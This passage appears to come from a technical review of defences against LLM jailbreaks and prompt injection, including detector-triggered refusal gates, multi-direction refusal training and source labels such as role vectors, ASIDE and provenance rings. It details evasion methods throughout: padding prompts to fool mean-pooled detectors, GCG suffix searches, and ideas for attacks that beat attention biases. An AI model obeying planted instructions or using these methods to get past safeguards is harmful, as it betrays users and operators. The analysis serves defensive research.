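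Bosco and Srinivasan investigated whether refusal works the same way in models without attention. Falcon-Mamba is a state-space model, which updates a fixed-size state at each token instead of looking back at earlier tokens. RWKV-6 is a recurrent model with a different update rule. Zamba2 combines state-space layers with a few attention layers.

The refusal direction transferred surprisingly well from Llama-3.1-8B to Falcon-Mamba. The researchers estimated it in Llama and rotated it to fit Falcon-Mamba's vectors. Removing the rotated direction from Falcon-Mamba raised the rate of harmful answers to 44.0%, about as much as removing Falcon-Mamba's own direction. A random direction put through the same procedure gave 9.0%.

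Directions worked better when estimated from a block's own output than from the running total of all the blocks' outputs so far. In one comparison on Falcon-Mamba, a gate that used the running total had an attack success rate of 100%, but only about a tenth of its answers to harmful prompts were coherent. The judge had counted incoherent text as harmful compliance.

The main fixed-prompt test used prefix injection, a template that pushes the model to open with a compliant phrase. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

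| Model | Type | Original | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | State-space | 98.0 | 5.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Attention | 98.0 | 14.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attention | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| RWKV-6 | Recurrent | 47.5 | 27.5 |
| Zamba2-7B, gate at attention output | Hybrid | 31.7 | 0.0 |
| Zamba2-7B, gate at state-space output | Hybrid | 31.7 | 5.0 |

On Falcon-Mamba and the two attention models, the detector fired on every harmful prompt in these tests, so m was zero and the gated figures measure a₁. Other attacks produced much higher values. With a role-play template, the gated ASR was 30.0% on Falcon-Mamba. With the same template on Mistral, the gate raised the ASR from 63.5% to 78.0%. Many steered answers on Falcon-Mamba opened with a disclaimer, then returned to the role and complied.

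The answers were also limited to 64 tokens. When the researchers allowed 256 tokens on Falcon-Mamba, the gated ASR rose to 17.5% for prefix injection and 55.0% for role-play, and most of the gated answers were incoherent. They tried weaker and stronger pushes and found none that both stopped the attacks and left the text readable.

### A fixed refusal does as well

The most informative experiment in the paper compares the gate with a canned refusal triggered by the same detector. At the gate's best setting, both versions reduced the attack success rate to 0% on a prefix-injection test. Both refused 2.0% of the safe XSTest prompts, the same as the undefended model. On OR-Bench-hard, a harder set of harmless prompts, the refusal rate rose from 32.5% for the undefended model to 46.3% with the gate and 47.5% with the canned refusal.

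Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that the gate "adds no defense strength of its own". Their other results suggest that it is sometimes weaker than a fixed refusal message, which sets a₁ to zero by construction and can't return to compliance after 64 tokens. On Mistral, the detector fired on all the role-play attacks, so a fixed refusal would have stopped them all.

This weakens the security argument for building the part that acts on the detector's output into the model. If an attacker can get past the detector, that part fails on the same prompts whether it is inside the model or outside it. A steered model may still give more useful refusals, as SafeSwitch did.

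A gate needs a detector because steering every prompt makes the model refuse too many harmless ones. With the steering direction always on, Falcon-Mamba refused 86.0% of harmless prompts worded to sound harmful, compared with 12.0% for both the gated and the undefended model. The gated model's 12.0% is somewhat optimistic, since the detector's training data included prompts of this kind. The detector wrongly flagged 21% of the prompts in OR-Bench-hard.

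### Searching with the gate switched on

Bosco and Srinivasan ran GCG, the gradient-guided token search, against Mistral with white-box access. For each of 100 harmful requests, they ran the search for 500 steps, with 256 candidates per step, to find a 20-token suffix that made a compliant opening more likely. They produced one set of suffixes by searching against the original model. For the gate-aware attack, they left the amplification on throughout the search, so the gradients included its effect.

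They then tested the suffixes against the original model, the normal selective gate, and a gate that was always on. The table shows attack success rates in percent, with a dash where they report no figure. The samples of 300 combine three runs.

| Judge and sample | Search ran against | No gate | Selective gate | Always-on gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma, 300 | Original model | 17.7 | 3.7 | – |
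| ShieldGemma, 300 | Gated model | – | 15.3 | 2.3 |
| ShieldGemma, 100 | Original model | 16.0 | 5.0 | – |
| ShieldGemma, 100 | Gated model | 16.0 | 12.0 | 5.0 |
| Llama Guard, 100 | Original model | 41.0 | 18.0 | – |
| Llama Guard, 100 | Gated model | 42.0 | 44.0 | – |

Over three runs, the gate-aware attack raised the selective gate's ASR from 3.7% to 15.3%. This removed most of the gate's protection, since ShieldGemma rated only 17.7% of ordinary GCG attacks as successful without a gate. The always-on gate kept ASR at 2.3%, but it refused 69% of the harmless prompts, compared with 11% for the selective gate.

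The attack therefore worked by lowering the detector's scores, which made the gate amplify the refusal direction at fewer layers. In the only run with all three ShieldGemma figures, a₀ is 16%, a₁ is 5% and the measured ASR is 12%, so the formula gives a miss rate of about 64%. This estimate could easily be well off, because it is based on counts of only 16, 5 and 12 successes.

The gate-aware attack removed most of the selective gate's protection by ShieldGemma's count and all of it by Llama Guard's. Bosco and Srinivasan attribute Llama Guard's result to the forced opening "Sure, here is", which they think it mistakes for compliance, and they trust ShieldGemma more. However, when two people labelled answers from Falcon-Mamba, Llama Guard agreed with them better than ShieldGemma did. Among the 97 answers compared, ShieldGemma missed 10 harmful ones and Llama Guard missed none. Nobody checked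 the judges against human labels on Mistral's answers under GCG, where the forced opening might cause more errors.

The same attack failed on Falcon-Mamba. The detector fired on all 100 attacked prompts, and the gate reduced the ASR from 15.0% to 1.0%. This is a good result, but the attack was rather weak, with only 15 successes without the gate.

In both experiments, the search optimized for a compliant answer from a model with amplification always on, not for a lower detector score. On Mistral the score fell as a side effect, and on Falcon-Mamba it apparently did not fall far enough. An attacker who knew the design would target the score directly.

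### Searching against the detector

The researchers did this too, on Falcon-Mamba, with a very different outcome. They searched for a suffix that would lower the detector's score on one set of harmful prompts, then added it to new ones. The search ran for 150 rounds of 64 candidates and needed the detector's score but no gradients. The suffix reduced the share of harmful prompts on which the detector fired from 100% to zero and raised the ASR from 6.7% to 95.0%, the same as with no defence.

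This attack works because the detector averages the hidden states of all the tokens in the prompt before scoring them, so enough harmless text can outweigh a harmful request. An attacker doesn't need to optimise the text. The table shows the results of appending ordinary harmless sentences to attack prompts. The last column gives the formula's prediction, using a₀ = 95% (from the suffix test) and a₁ = 2.5% (from the first row).

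| Sentences added | Detector fires (%) | Measured ASR (%) | Predicted ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 81 | 19.0 | 20.1 |
| 6 | 30 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| 8 | 6 | 90.0 | 89.5 |

The predictions are within about one percentage point of the results. Falcon-Mamba answered the padded requests about as readily as the original ones, so a₀ did not fall as the attacker raised m. Fooling the detector did not make a harmful answer harder to get here, despite the hope that it would, because the attacker could leave the request unchanged and add padding next to it.

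Bosco and Srinivasan propose two repairs, one of which is to lower the threshold. The optimised suffix reduced the median score from 7.8 to −7.7, which is below the original threshold of 0 but still far above the score of typical harmless prompts, about −24. With the threshold set so that 1% of harmless prompts trigger the detector, it caught every prompt with the suffix and every padded prompt, even with 256 added sentences. But lowering the threshold on the same probe can only increase false alarms, and the probe already flagged 21% of OR-Bench-hard at the original threshold. The paper gives no OR-Bench result for the new threshold.

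The other repair scores every token separately and gives the most suspicious tokens the most weight:

s_pool = Σ softmax(τs)ₜ sₜ,

where sₜ is the harm score of token t and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Suppose a prompt has 5 tokens that score 8 and an attacker appends 15 that score −8. The plain average is −4, so the detector stays silent. With τ = 1, each harmful token gets almost nine million times the weight of an added one, and the pooled score stays at almost exactly 8.

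This fix is sensible because tokens at the end of a prompt can't change the hidden states of earlier tokens. The researchers ran 200 rounds of search against the new detector, and it still fired on every attacked prompt. But their search could only append text. An attacker can also reword the request or put text before it, which can change the hidden states of the request itself. Bosco and Srinivasan acknowledge that they didn't test rewriting, which many automated jailbreaks use.

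The wording around a request can defeat a detector without any search. On RWKV-6, a well-known role-play template reduced the share of harmful prompts that triggered the detector from 100% to 0%. A detector transferred from Llama also missed these prompts. The ASR on them without the gate was only 19.0%, so a miss led to a successful attack less often than on Falcon-Mamba.

A detector can also fail by recognising the attack's format instead of the harmful request. At first, the detectors for Mistral and Llama flagged every harmless prompt inside a jailbreak template. Adding such prompts to the training data fixed this on both models and at Zamba2's attention output, but the detector at Zamba2's state-space output still flagged all of them. Bosco and Srinivasan consider that detector unfit for deployment, even though that version of the gate has a low ASR in the earlier table.

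### Nudging hidden states instead of changing the prompt

*CLEAR*, whose gate sets the strength of a safety adapter, reports a different kind of adaptive test, which it describes as exploratory. The test uses 100 harmful HarmBench prompts and lets the attacker change Gemma-2-2B's hidden states directly. At a chosen layer, the attack adds a number of at most 0.001 in absolute value to each entry of every token's vector. It has ten gradient steps to find additions that make a compliant opening more likely. The table shows attack success rates in percent at three depths.

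| Where the attack acts | *CLEAR* | Always-on adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.0 | 54.0 | 47.0 |
| Middle layer | 7.1 | 48.0 | 35.0 |
| Final layer | 18.4 | 31.0 | 22.0 |

*CLEAR* did best at every depth, though its lead over fine-tuning at the final layer is too small to mean much with 100 prompts.

The attack's objective rewards a compliant opening but has no term for the gate score g, so the test did not target the gate. The paper does not specify whether the altered hidden states enter the separate pass that computes g. If they don't, the gate received the plain harmful prompt and the attack could not have changed g. The paper lists as a limitation that unsafe prompts with low gate scores can bypass the adapter.

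The *CLEAR* model also had extra protection in this test. The designers recorded its hidden states on harmless prompts and found the 128 directions, out of 2,304 dimensions, along which those states vary most. During the attack, the software pulled the hidden states towards the space spanned by these directions, and pulled harder when g was high. At the strongest setting, it kept only 5% of any component outside that space, which could remove most of a small artificial change regardless of what the adapter did. The other two models had no gate to control such a correction, so the comparison can't isolate the adapter's contribution. An attacker who knew about the correction could look for changes along the 128 directions, which it would leave intact.

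These changes are not prompts, either. Adding 0.001 to some entries of a token's embedding generally produces a vector that belongs to no token, so no text could reproduce an attack on the embeddings. It may also be impossible to find a prompt that produces the altered hidden states deeper in the model.

In another respect, the attack is much weaker than a prompt, because changing a few words can move hidden states much further than 0.001 per entry and towards a different meaning. The results therefore give neither an upper nor a lower limit on what a prompt-based attack could achieve. Anyone who could alter hidden states inside a running system could presumably also set g to zero.

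The test shows that always-on safety training can be fragile, since tiny changes broke the conventional adapter on about half the prompts. But it provides very little evidence about an attacker who writes prompts to get a low gate score.

### A gate that cleared 116 harmful prompts

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, November 2026) describes a gate that the researchers built and then abandoned. The gate was a classifier separate from the model, but it followed the same logic. If the classifier flagged a prompt, the software paraphrased it, put markers around it and told the model to treat the marked text as data. Other prompts went to the model unchanged, to spare harmless users the side effects.

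The classifier missed 116 of 300 harmful HarmBench prompts (39%). Those prompts accounted for 73% of all successful attacks on the design. Bayoumi and colleagues removed the gate and applied the protection to every request.

Their figures also suggest that the misses were not random. The gated design had an ASR of 26.3% on Qwen2.5-7B and 14.7% on Llama-3.1-8B, or about 123 successes in 600 attempts across the two. If the 73% covers both models together, attacks succeeded on about 39% of the cleared prompts and 9% of the flagged ones. Without any defence, the models gave harmful answers to 28% of all the prompts. The classifier seems to have cleared the prompts that the models were most likely to answer, which makes sense if some harmful requests are hard to recognise for both a classifier and a safety-trained model. A designer who estimates a₀ from the average undefended ASR may therefore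 underestimate how often attacks succeed on the prompts the classifier misses.

All of these results come from fixed prompts. Bayoumi and colleagues ran their adaptive attack only on the simpler defences and the final version, not on the gated design. In this attack, a Mistral model with black-box access writes a prompt, reads the reply and tries again, up to ten times. The table shows attack success rates in percent. The self-reminder adds a safety note after the user's message, and spotlighting marks the message as data.

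| Defence | Qwen, fixed prompts | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed prompts | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 74.3 | 21.7 | 47.7 |
| Classifier gate | 26.3 | – | 14.7 | – |
| Self-reminder | 23.3 | 60.3 | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| Spotlighting | 20.3 | 56.7 | 7.0 | 31.3 |
| Final layered version | 9.7 | 45.0 | 4.0 | 11.7 |

Even with fixed prompts, the gated design did worse than spotlighting applied to everything. Repeated attempts would probably have hurt it further. If ten prompts each had an independent 39% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance of at least one getting past it would be over 99%, though real attempts aren't fully independent.

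The final version combines spotlighting and the self-reminder with a check in which the model rereads its own answer in a fresh context. On fixed prompts, most of its advantage over spotlighting comes from that check. The final version also refused more harmless requests, with refusals on the safe XSTest prompts rising from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. Bayoumi and colleagues had added the gate to avoid such refusals.

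Fixed prompts were also a poor guide to which defence to choose. On Llama, spotlighting and the self-reminder looked equally good on them, but when the attacker had ten attempts, spotlighting failed almost twice as often. Most of the attacker's gains came from trying again. On a sample of 100 requests to Qwen with the final defence, an attacker that never saw the replies succeeded on 41, and one that read them succeeded on 48. Hiding the reason for a refusal would therefore do little to stop this kind of attacker.

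### Several refusal directions instead of one

Engineers call a system fail-open if it lets things through when part of it breaks, and fail-closed if it blocks them. A detector-triggered gate fails open, because when the detector misses a harmful request, the original model handles it. Coalson and Hong argue that the original model's refusals are fail-open too, since removing one direction is often enough to disable them. They propose training the model to refuse in several independent ways.

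Their method starts by finding a direction whose removal disables refusal. The researchers then train the model to refuse harmful requests while deleting that direction from the hidden states at every layer, so the model has to learn another way to refuse. After each round, they look for a new direction in the retrained model, and the next round deletes it along with the earlier ones, for ten rounds in total. On harmless prompts, they delete nothing, and a second loss term keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones. The finished model runs normally, with no detector or gate.

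On Llama3-8B, deleting all ten directions from the finished model raised the ASR only from 0% to 1%. In a comparison model, each training round deleted only the newest direction. Deleting all ten from that model raised its ASR to 97%, because it still relied on the old directions.

Coalson and Hong tested five models with six jailbreak methods. Three of the methods, GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, searched for prompts that worked on each retrained model separately. PAIR does this by having a language model rewrite the request after reading each reply. The other three methods used fixed templates or rewrote each request without reference to the target model. The table gives the average ASR over the six methods and the share of 50 safe XSTest prompts that each model answered, both in percent.

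| Model | ASR, original | ASR, retrained | Safe prompts answered, original | Safe prompts answered, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 14.2 | 1.0 | 72 | 46 |
| Llama3-8B | 10.9 | 0.5 | 98 | 92 |
| Gemma2-2B | 40.9 | 1.1 | 98 | 88 |
| Gemma2-9B | 47.5 | 4.6 | 100 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5 | 1.1 | 94 | 96 |

The average ASR across the five models was 1.6%, and none of the three searches succeeded more than 4% of the time on any retrained model. The defence was more vulnerable to an unusual format than to these optimised attacks. The worst result came from FlipAttack, which scrambles the order of the words and needs no search. It still succeeded on 21.5% of requests to Gemma2-9B, down from 82.0%.

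The searches were a fairer test than running GCG against a model with a separate detector, because a retrained model has no such component and an attack that looks for a compliant answer acts on the whole defence. But none of the searches tried to suppress all the known refusal directions together, which an informed attacker with white-box access could do. On Llama3-8B, AutoDAN and PAIR already weakened the first two directions by more than half and the next three by 25% to 45%. The last five were almost inactive on every kind of prompt, so it is unclear what they do, or what makes the model refuse when all ten are removed.

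Over-refusal also rose. Coalson and Hong report that the retrained models answered 88.5% of harmless prompts, but this figure averages results on XSTest with results on ordinary instructions. On XSTest alone, the average fell from 92.4% to 79.6%, even though the training data included 200 other XSTest prompts.

If results like these held up against stronger attacks, a missed detection would matter much less. With a₀ at 1.6%, the ASR would be 1.6% even if the detector missed every attack. The detector would then add little protection against these attacks, and its false alarms would be harder to justify.

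## Designers' tests of labels that mark where each token came from

The application supplies the source labels, so they don't rely on a harm detector. It's less certain how much protection they give once the model has them.

### Attention without a source

A standard transformer has no variable that records who wrote a piece of text. The attention score between two tokens is q·k/√d, where the query q and key k are vectors of length d computed from the tokens' hidden states. In the first layer, the score depends only on which tokens they are and on their positions, and a position doesn't identify an author. Ignoring position, if a query is (2, 1) and the key for "delete" is (1, 1), the score is 3/√2, about 2.1, whether the user typed "delete" or a web page contained it.

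In deeper layers, a hidden state contains information from earlier tokens, so the model can often detect that it is processing a document. Zverev and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish instructions from data inside an ordinary fine-tuned model, and the probes became reliable only after several layers. The model has to infer the difference from context, and in a prompt injection the attacker writes part of that context. Researchers call this problem instruction-data confusion. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a model with this problem to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full privileges.

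Chat models receive special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins. But only a few tokens carry this signal, and *Instructional Segment Embedding* argues that it probably fades over a long document. Attackers may also find out what the markers are and exploit them.

### A role vector at the input

*Instructional Segment Embedding* gives every token one of four labels: system, user, data or output. A learned table holds one vector per label, and the software adds that vector to the token's embedding:

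x = E_token[t] + E_role[h],

where t is the token and h its label. If the embedding of "delete" is (1, 1) and the data vector is (0.2, −0.3), the model receives (1.2, 0.7) when the word comes from a document. For a model with 4,096 entries per vector, the table has only 16,384 numbers, though the designers also retrained all the model's other weights.

One set of tests used 208 documents, each with a planted instruction to print the word "hacked". On a version of Llama-2-13B trained without attack examples, the role vectors lowered the average success rate of four fixed attacks from 49.4% to 33.7%. The success rate of the most effective attack, which puts a fake finished answer before the planted instruction, fell from 92.8% to 59.6%.

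When the training data included attack examples, the model blocked over 99% of these attacks, with or without role vectors. Those examples all had the planted text at the end of the document. When the designers put it at both the beginning and the end, the attacks' average success rate rose to 17.1% without role vectors and 9.7% with them.

The role vectors' effect also depended on the markers they were meant to improve on. In a wider test of 17 attacks, again without attack examples in training, the vectors lowered the attacks' average success rate from 75% to 49% when special tokens also marked the parts of the input. They made no difference when ordinary text marked the parts instead.

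The designers then deliberately mislabelled documents as user text. In one version of Llama-3-8B, the role vectors had cut the success rate of a plain planted instruction from 35.6% to 17.8%. Mislabelling raised the rate only to 23.6%, so about two thirds of the benefit didn't depend on the correct label. In a version trained on attack examples, mislabelling raised the rate from 13.0% to 23.1%, above the 16.3% for the model without role vectors.

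In the one adaptive test of prompt injection, GPT-4o repeatedly revised the planted text. Across three versions of the model, the attack succeeded 35% to 87% of the time without role vectors and 30% to 65% of the time with them. Adaptive jailbreaks succeeded on at least 96% of 50 harmful requests, with or without role vectors. The designers had expected this because they had not trained the model on jailbreaks and because an attacker can target the model directly.

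### Turning the data by 90 degrees

ASIDE, the design of Zverev and colleagues, also acts only at the input. Instead of adding a vector, it splits the embedding of each data token into pairs of entries and rotates every pair by 90 degrees:

(x₁, x₂) → (−x₂, x₁).

The rotation turns the vector (3, 1) into (−1, 3). The length is still √10, and the two vectors are at right angles because their dot product is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no trainable parameters. The model learns to use it during ordinary fine-tuning.

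Zverev and colleagues measured the effect with a separation score. They inserted an unrelated instruction into each prompt, once among the real instructions and once in the data. The score is

(cases where the model follows it as an instruction and ignores it as data) / (cases where the model follows it as an instruction).

The table gives the scores for four of the six models, in percent.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Role vectors | Rotation |
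|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7 | 68.5 | 81.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 | 62.2 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8 | 41.9 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.3 | 34.7 | 71.4 |

On all six models, the rotation raised the score by 12.3 to 44.1 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. None of the training data contained attacks, so the gains seem to come from the rotation itself. The largest gain, on Mistral-7B, is less impressive because with the rotation that model followed the inserted instruction 25.3% of the time when it was supposed to, down from 45.0%.

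To choose the angle, the researchers trained versions of Qwen3-8B with eight rotations between 22.5 and 180 degrees. The score peaked at 71.4% with a 90-degree rotation and was lower at smaller and larger angles. A 180-degree rotation makes the two versions point in opposite directions, turning (3, 1) into (−3, −1), so making them as different as possible isn't the best choice. Nobody has established why 90 degrees works better, and the test covered only one model.

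The rotation also kept instructions and data distinguishable deeper into the model. With either design, probes could tell the two apart perfectly at the input. In later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' accuracy with role vectors dropped to about what it was in an ordinary model, but it stayed higher with the rotation.

Zverev and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the rotation. When they left planted instructions unrotated, as if they were real instructions, the model followed them almost twice as often. This is better evidence that the model uses the label than the mislabelling test gave for role vectors, where most of the benefit sometimes remained despite the wrong labels.

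Results against fixed prompt injections varied a lot between models. On attacks that ask for the word "hacked" at the end of a document, the success rate fell from 47.0% to 8.1% on Qwen3-8B but only from 44.3% to 43.7% on Llama 2 7B. The original tests included no attacks optimised against the rotation and no tools. In a later comparison by Shilov and colleagues, a model with ASIDE completed only 10% of users' tasks on AgentDojo.

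### Adding the label at every layer

If a label fades on its way through the model, a designer can add it again at each layer. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2025) gives every layer its own table of role vectors, which takes about 400,000 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B with three labels. Many newer transformers treat word order similarly, using position information in the attention blocks of every layer, while early transformers added it only at the input.

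Kariyappa and Suh compared their design with one that adds role vectors only at the input. They trained three models on examples of planted instructions, then attacked the models with four fixed prompts and with GCG, the gradient-guided token search. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Fixed prompts, input only (worst) | GCG, input only | GCG, every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
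| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5 | 48.1 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5 | 36.6 | 22.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 19.9 | 11.3 |

Results on the fixed prompts gave almost no indication of how well GCG would work. GCG ran for only 50 steps here, so a longer search would probably have done better against both designs. Kariyappa and Suh also tried another form of training, which shows the model pairs of better and worse answers. With that training and labels at every layer, GCG succeeded between 1.6% and 5.2% of the time after 200 steps. None of these searches targeted the labels specifically.

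### Four rings and an attention bias

Role vectors and rotations give the model information about the source, but the model has to learn what to do with it. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, also use the label to change the attention scores directly. Their Provenance-Aware Transformer assigns each token to one of four "rings":

- Ring 0 is the operator's system prompt.
- Ring 1 is text the model has written.
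- Ring 2 is the user's text and anything else the application trusts.
- Ring 3 is untrusted text from outside.

The software first adds an origin embedding to each token, much as *Instructional Segment Embedding* does, but multiplies it by a learned scale α:

x = E_token[t] + α·E_origin[r],

where r is the token's ring. The scale starts at 0.1. It is there because the next step in the model normalises each vector to a standard size. If the token embeddings doubled in length during training and the origin embeddings stayed the same, the label's share of the normalised vector would be roughly halved. Training can correct this by raising α. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model could also learn longer origin embeddings, but a single number is easier to adjust.

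The third part is the attention bias. When token i attends to token j, the score becomes

q_i·k_j/√d + b(r_i, r_j).

The bias b comes from a table with one number for each pair of rings. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so a bias of b multiplies a token's attention weight by e^b before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. Suppose a trusted and an untrusted token have equal scores, and the untrusted one gets a bias of −5. Since e^−5 is about 0.0067, the untrusted token's share of their combined attention drops from 50% to about 0.7%. Zhang and colleagues don't publish their bias values, so −5 is only an illustration.

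Two of the table's 16 entries start out strongly negative, and the rest start at zero. The negative entries reduce attention to Ring 3 from the model's own text and from the user's text. Without the second reduction, if a user's question came after a web page, the question's hidden states could absorb a planted instruction and pass it on to the answer. Every attention head in every layer uses the same 16 numbers.

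### Training the rings

The first training stage uses 105,000 examples of conversation, exam questions, arithmetic and code. It teaches the model to do ordinary tasks with the new parts in place. Two extra losses shape the origin embeddings of the system prompt (e₀) and the user (e₂):

L_orth = (cosine of the angle between e₀ and e₂)²,

L_auth = max(0, ‖e₂‖ − ‖e₀‖ + m).

The first loss pushes the system and user embeddings towards a right angle. The second trains the system embedding to be longer than the user embedding by at least m. For example, if the system embedding has length 1.0, the user embedding has length 0.8 and m is 0.5, the second loss is 0.3. Neither loss involves Ring 3.

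The second stage teaches the model to ignore Ring 3. It uses 60,200 examples, 24,079 of which contain a planted instruction. For those, the correct answer is the same as it would be without the planted text.

The table shows what each part contributed on Llama-3-8B. The first three columns give the percentage of fixed attacks that succeeded. The first column covers attacks like those in training, and the next two cover unfamiliar tasks. The last column shows how often an AI judge preferred the model's answers to the original model's on ordinary requests, corrected for length, so 50% means equal quality.

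| Version | Familiar attacks | Classification | Maths problems | Preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.50 | 24.14 | 17.22 | – |
| Fine-tuned without rings | 0.80 | 8.62 | 0.33 | 58.1 |
| Full design | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 48.8 |
| Full design without first stage | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 28.7 |
| Full design with bias switched off | 72.04 | 89.66 | 67.56 | – |

Skipping the first stage left the model just as safe but much less useful. Fine-tuning also provided most of the protection on Llama, and it worked nearly as well without the rings. The clearest evidence for the rings comes from Mistral-7B on another set of unfamiliar classification tasks, where attacks succeeded 17.77% of the time with fine-tuning alone and 0.03% of the time with the full design.

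Switching off the bias made Llama far more vulnerable than the original model, even with the origin embeddings still in place. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bias accounts for most of the suppression, which is true of the model they trained. But the bias was on during training, so there was little pressure on the other weights to learn to suppress Ring 3. To find out whether the bias is necessary, they would need to train a model with origin embeddings and no bias.

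### Labels that point to the attack

In the second-stage examples, Zhang and colleagues labelled only the planted instruction as Ring 3 and the document around it as Ring 2. The test of familiar attacks came from the same dataset, so its labels also showed the model exactly where the attack was.

In a real application, nothing identifies which sentence on a web page is an attack. If something did, the application could delete that sentence, which would reduce the attack success rate to zero without any change to the model. Zhang and colleagues suggest putting all untrusted outside text in Ring 3, but the bias would then suppress the whole page, including whatever the user wanted from it. They acknowledge this limitation and recommend finer labels for applications that need to act on outside text.

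The published results don't show how well the model can summarise or answer questions about a document that is entirely in Ring 3. The test of answer quality uses ordinary requests. For the unfamiliar tasks, Zhang and colleagues report how often attacks succeeded but not how often the model did the task correctly, and a model that couldn't read the document at all would also resist every attack in it.

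The same problem affects a test in which the researchers put jailbreak prompts in Ring 3 and a harmless task in the other rings. The jailbreaks' success rate fell from 41.04% to zero on Mistral-7B and also reached zero on two other models, as would be expected if the models hardly read Ring 3. The test also differs from an ordinary jailbreak, which comes from the user and would be in Ring 2.

### Two white-box attacks on the rings

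Zhang and colleagues also ran two gradient-based attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with access to its weights. GCG optimises a suffix to the planted instruction, while NeuExe optimises text both before and after it. Each attack ran for 2,000 steps to find text that would work across many prompts. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Version | GCG | NeuExe |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.71 | 48.44 |
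| Fine-tuned without rings | 3.19 | 19.69 |
| Full design | 1.44 | 1.56 |

The paper's discussion gives slightly different figures for NeuExe, a drop from 47.81% to 0.87%. Either way, the rings helped considerably against NeuExe, whereas fine-tuning alone had already removed nearly all of GCG's successes.

It isn't clear whether the researchers ran a new search against each version or reused text optimised on the original model. The paper describes the attacks as optimised against the defence, but its set-up description names only Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The difference matters, since reused text can fail just because training has changed the weights. For example, Bosco and Srinivasan's gate on Mistral looked much safer against reused suffixes than against new ones.

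Even if the searches ran against the full design, Zhang and colleagues describe no change to either attack that would target the rings. They argue correctly that an attacker gets no gradient that could move a token out of Ring 3, but the attacker only needs the planted text to influence the answer. If the bias is −5, a planted token whose raw attention score is 5 points higher than a trusted token's gets the same weight. A redesigned attack could reward high raw scores as well as the desired answer. Rewarding high scores might also make the search easier, because a strong bias shrinks the effect of every planted token and leaves an ordinary search with little to guide it.

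An informed attacker would also look for tokens that can still attend to Ring 3 without restriction. The bias table doesn't restrict Ring 0 tokens, because the system prompt normally comes before any outside text. If an application inserted another system message after a web page, that message's tokens could carry information from an instruction planted in the page, and the model could use that information when generating its answer.

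The bias could be so strong that Ring 3 text has practically no effect on the answer. Then no attack in that text would work, however it was worded, but the model couldn't use documents labeled Ring 3 either. A convincing test would label whole documents as Ring 3, require the model to answer questions about them, and run the redesigned attack on the same system.

### Attackers that don't need gradients

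A flat gradient doesn't stop an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning. *SecOPD* (2026) reports results for such an attacker against a different defence, Meta-SecAlign, a model fine-tuned to ignore planted instructions. The attacker succeeded 94.0% of the time, almost as often as against the undefended model. Fixed attacks succeeded 28.9% of the time and a basic adaptive attack only 5.5%, so an adaptive attack isn't necessarily a stronger test than fixed prompts.

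*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also found that adaptive attacks had higher success rates against every type of defence it tested. The rings might still withstand an attack by reinforcement learning, because a strong bias could leave the attacker with too few successes to learn from. But the low success rates for GCG and NeuExe don't rule out that such an attack would succeed.

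Attackers might change their goal as well as their wording. Zhang and colleagues allow Ring 3 text to inform the answer but don't want it to act as an instruction. A planted hotel review could state, without giving any instruction, that the competing hotel has closed, and an agent that relies on it may book the attacker's hotel. A label can mark the review as data, but the model still has to determine whether the review is true.

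### When the labels are wrong

All four designs assume that the application labels its sources correctly. Zhang and colleagues point out that an application already knows which text came from the system prompt, the user or an outside document. That assumption is reasonable for an email program that fetches messages itself, but a user may paste a stranger's email into a chat window. If the application labels everything in the window as user text, a planted instruction in that email is assigned to Ring 2, and the bias does not affect it.

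The label on a piece of text can also change as an agent works. If an agent copies a planted sentence from a web page into its notes, the sentence becomes text the model has written, so it belongs to Ring 1 and later steps can read it without restriction. The designers' tests of the role vectors and ASIDE covered only attacks in single exchanges, where this can't happen. An application could prevent the change by giving the notes the label of the least trusted text the agent had read, but after one web page, almost everything the agent wrote would be labeled untrusted.

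The designs also assume that untrusted text never contains legitimate instructions. But a coding agent may have to follow a project's installation guide, or a tool may return an error message with instructions to put the date in another format. The application could put the installation guide in a trusted ring, but an attacker who edited the guide could then give the agent instructions with the user's authority.

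## Learned attention gates under black-box and white-box attack

Zhang and colleagues' rings apply the same table of attention biases in every head. Heads of Security, which Shilov and colleagues published in October 2026, gives each head its own table and leaves the model's other weights unchanged. The designers first tested it with a black-box attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which succeeded at most 10% of the time in the main test. They also ran a white-box search that an AI agent had redesigned to defeat the gates. This search broke the gates in most cases, but needed about three times as much computation as it did against the model without them.

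### A table of gates for every head

Each token belongs to one of three channels. The trusted channel holds the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's own text, and the untrusted channel holds tool outputs. The template channel holds the markers that separate speakers' turns and the token that opens the input. Attention heads often put much of their attention on that first token when no other token is relevant, which is a good reason to keep it separate from the user's text.

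A head's table has nine numbers, one for each combination of the channel of the token that attends and the channel of the token it attends to. If g is the number for a particular combination, the attention score becomes

q·k/√d + log σ(g),

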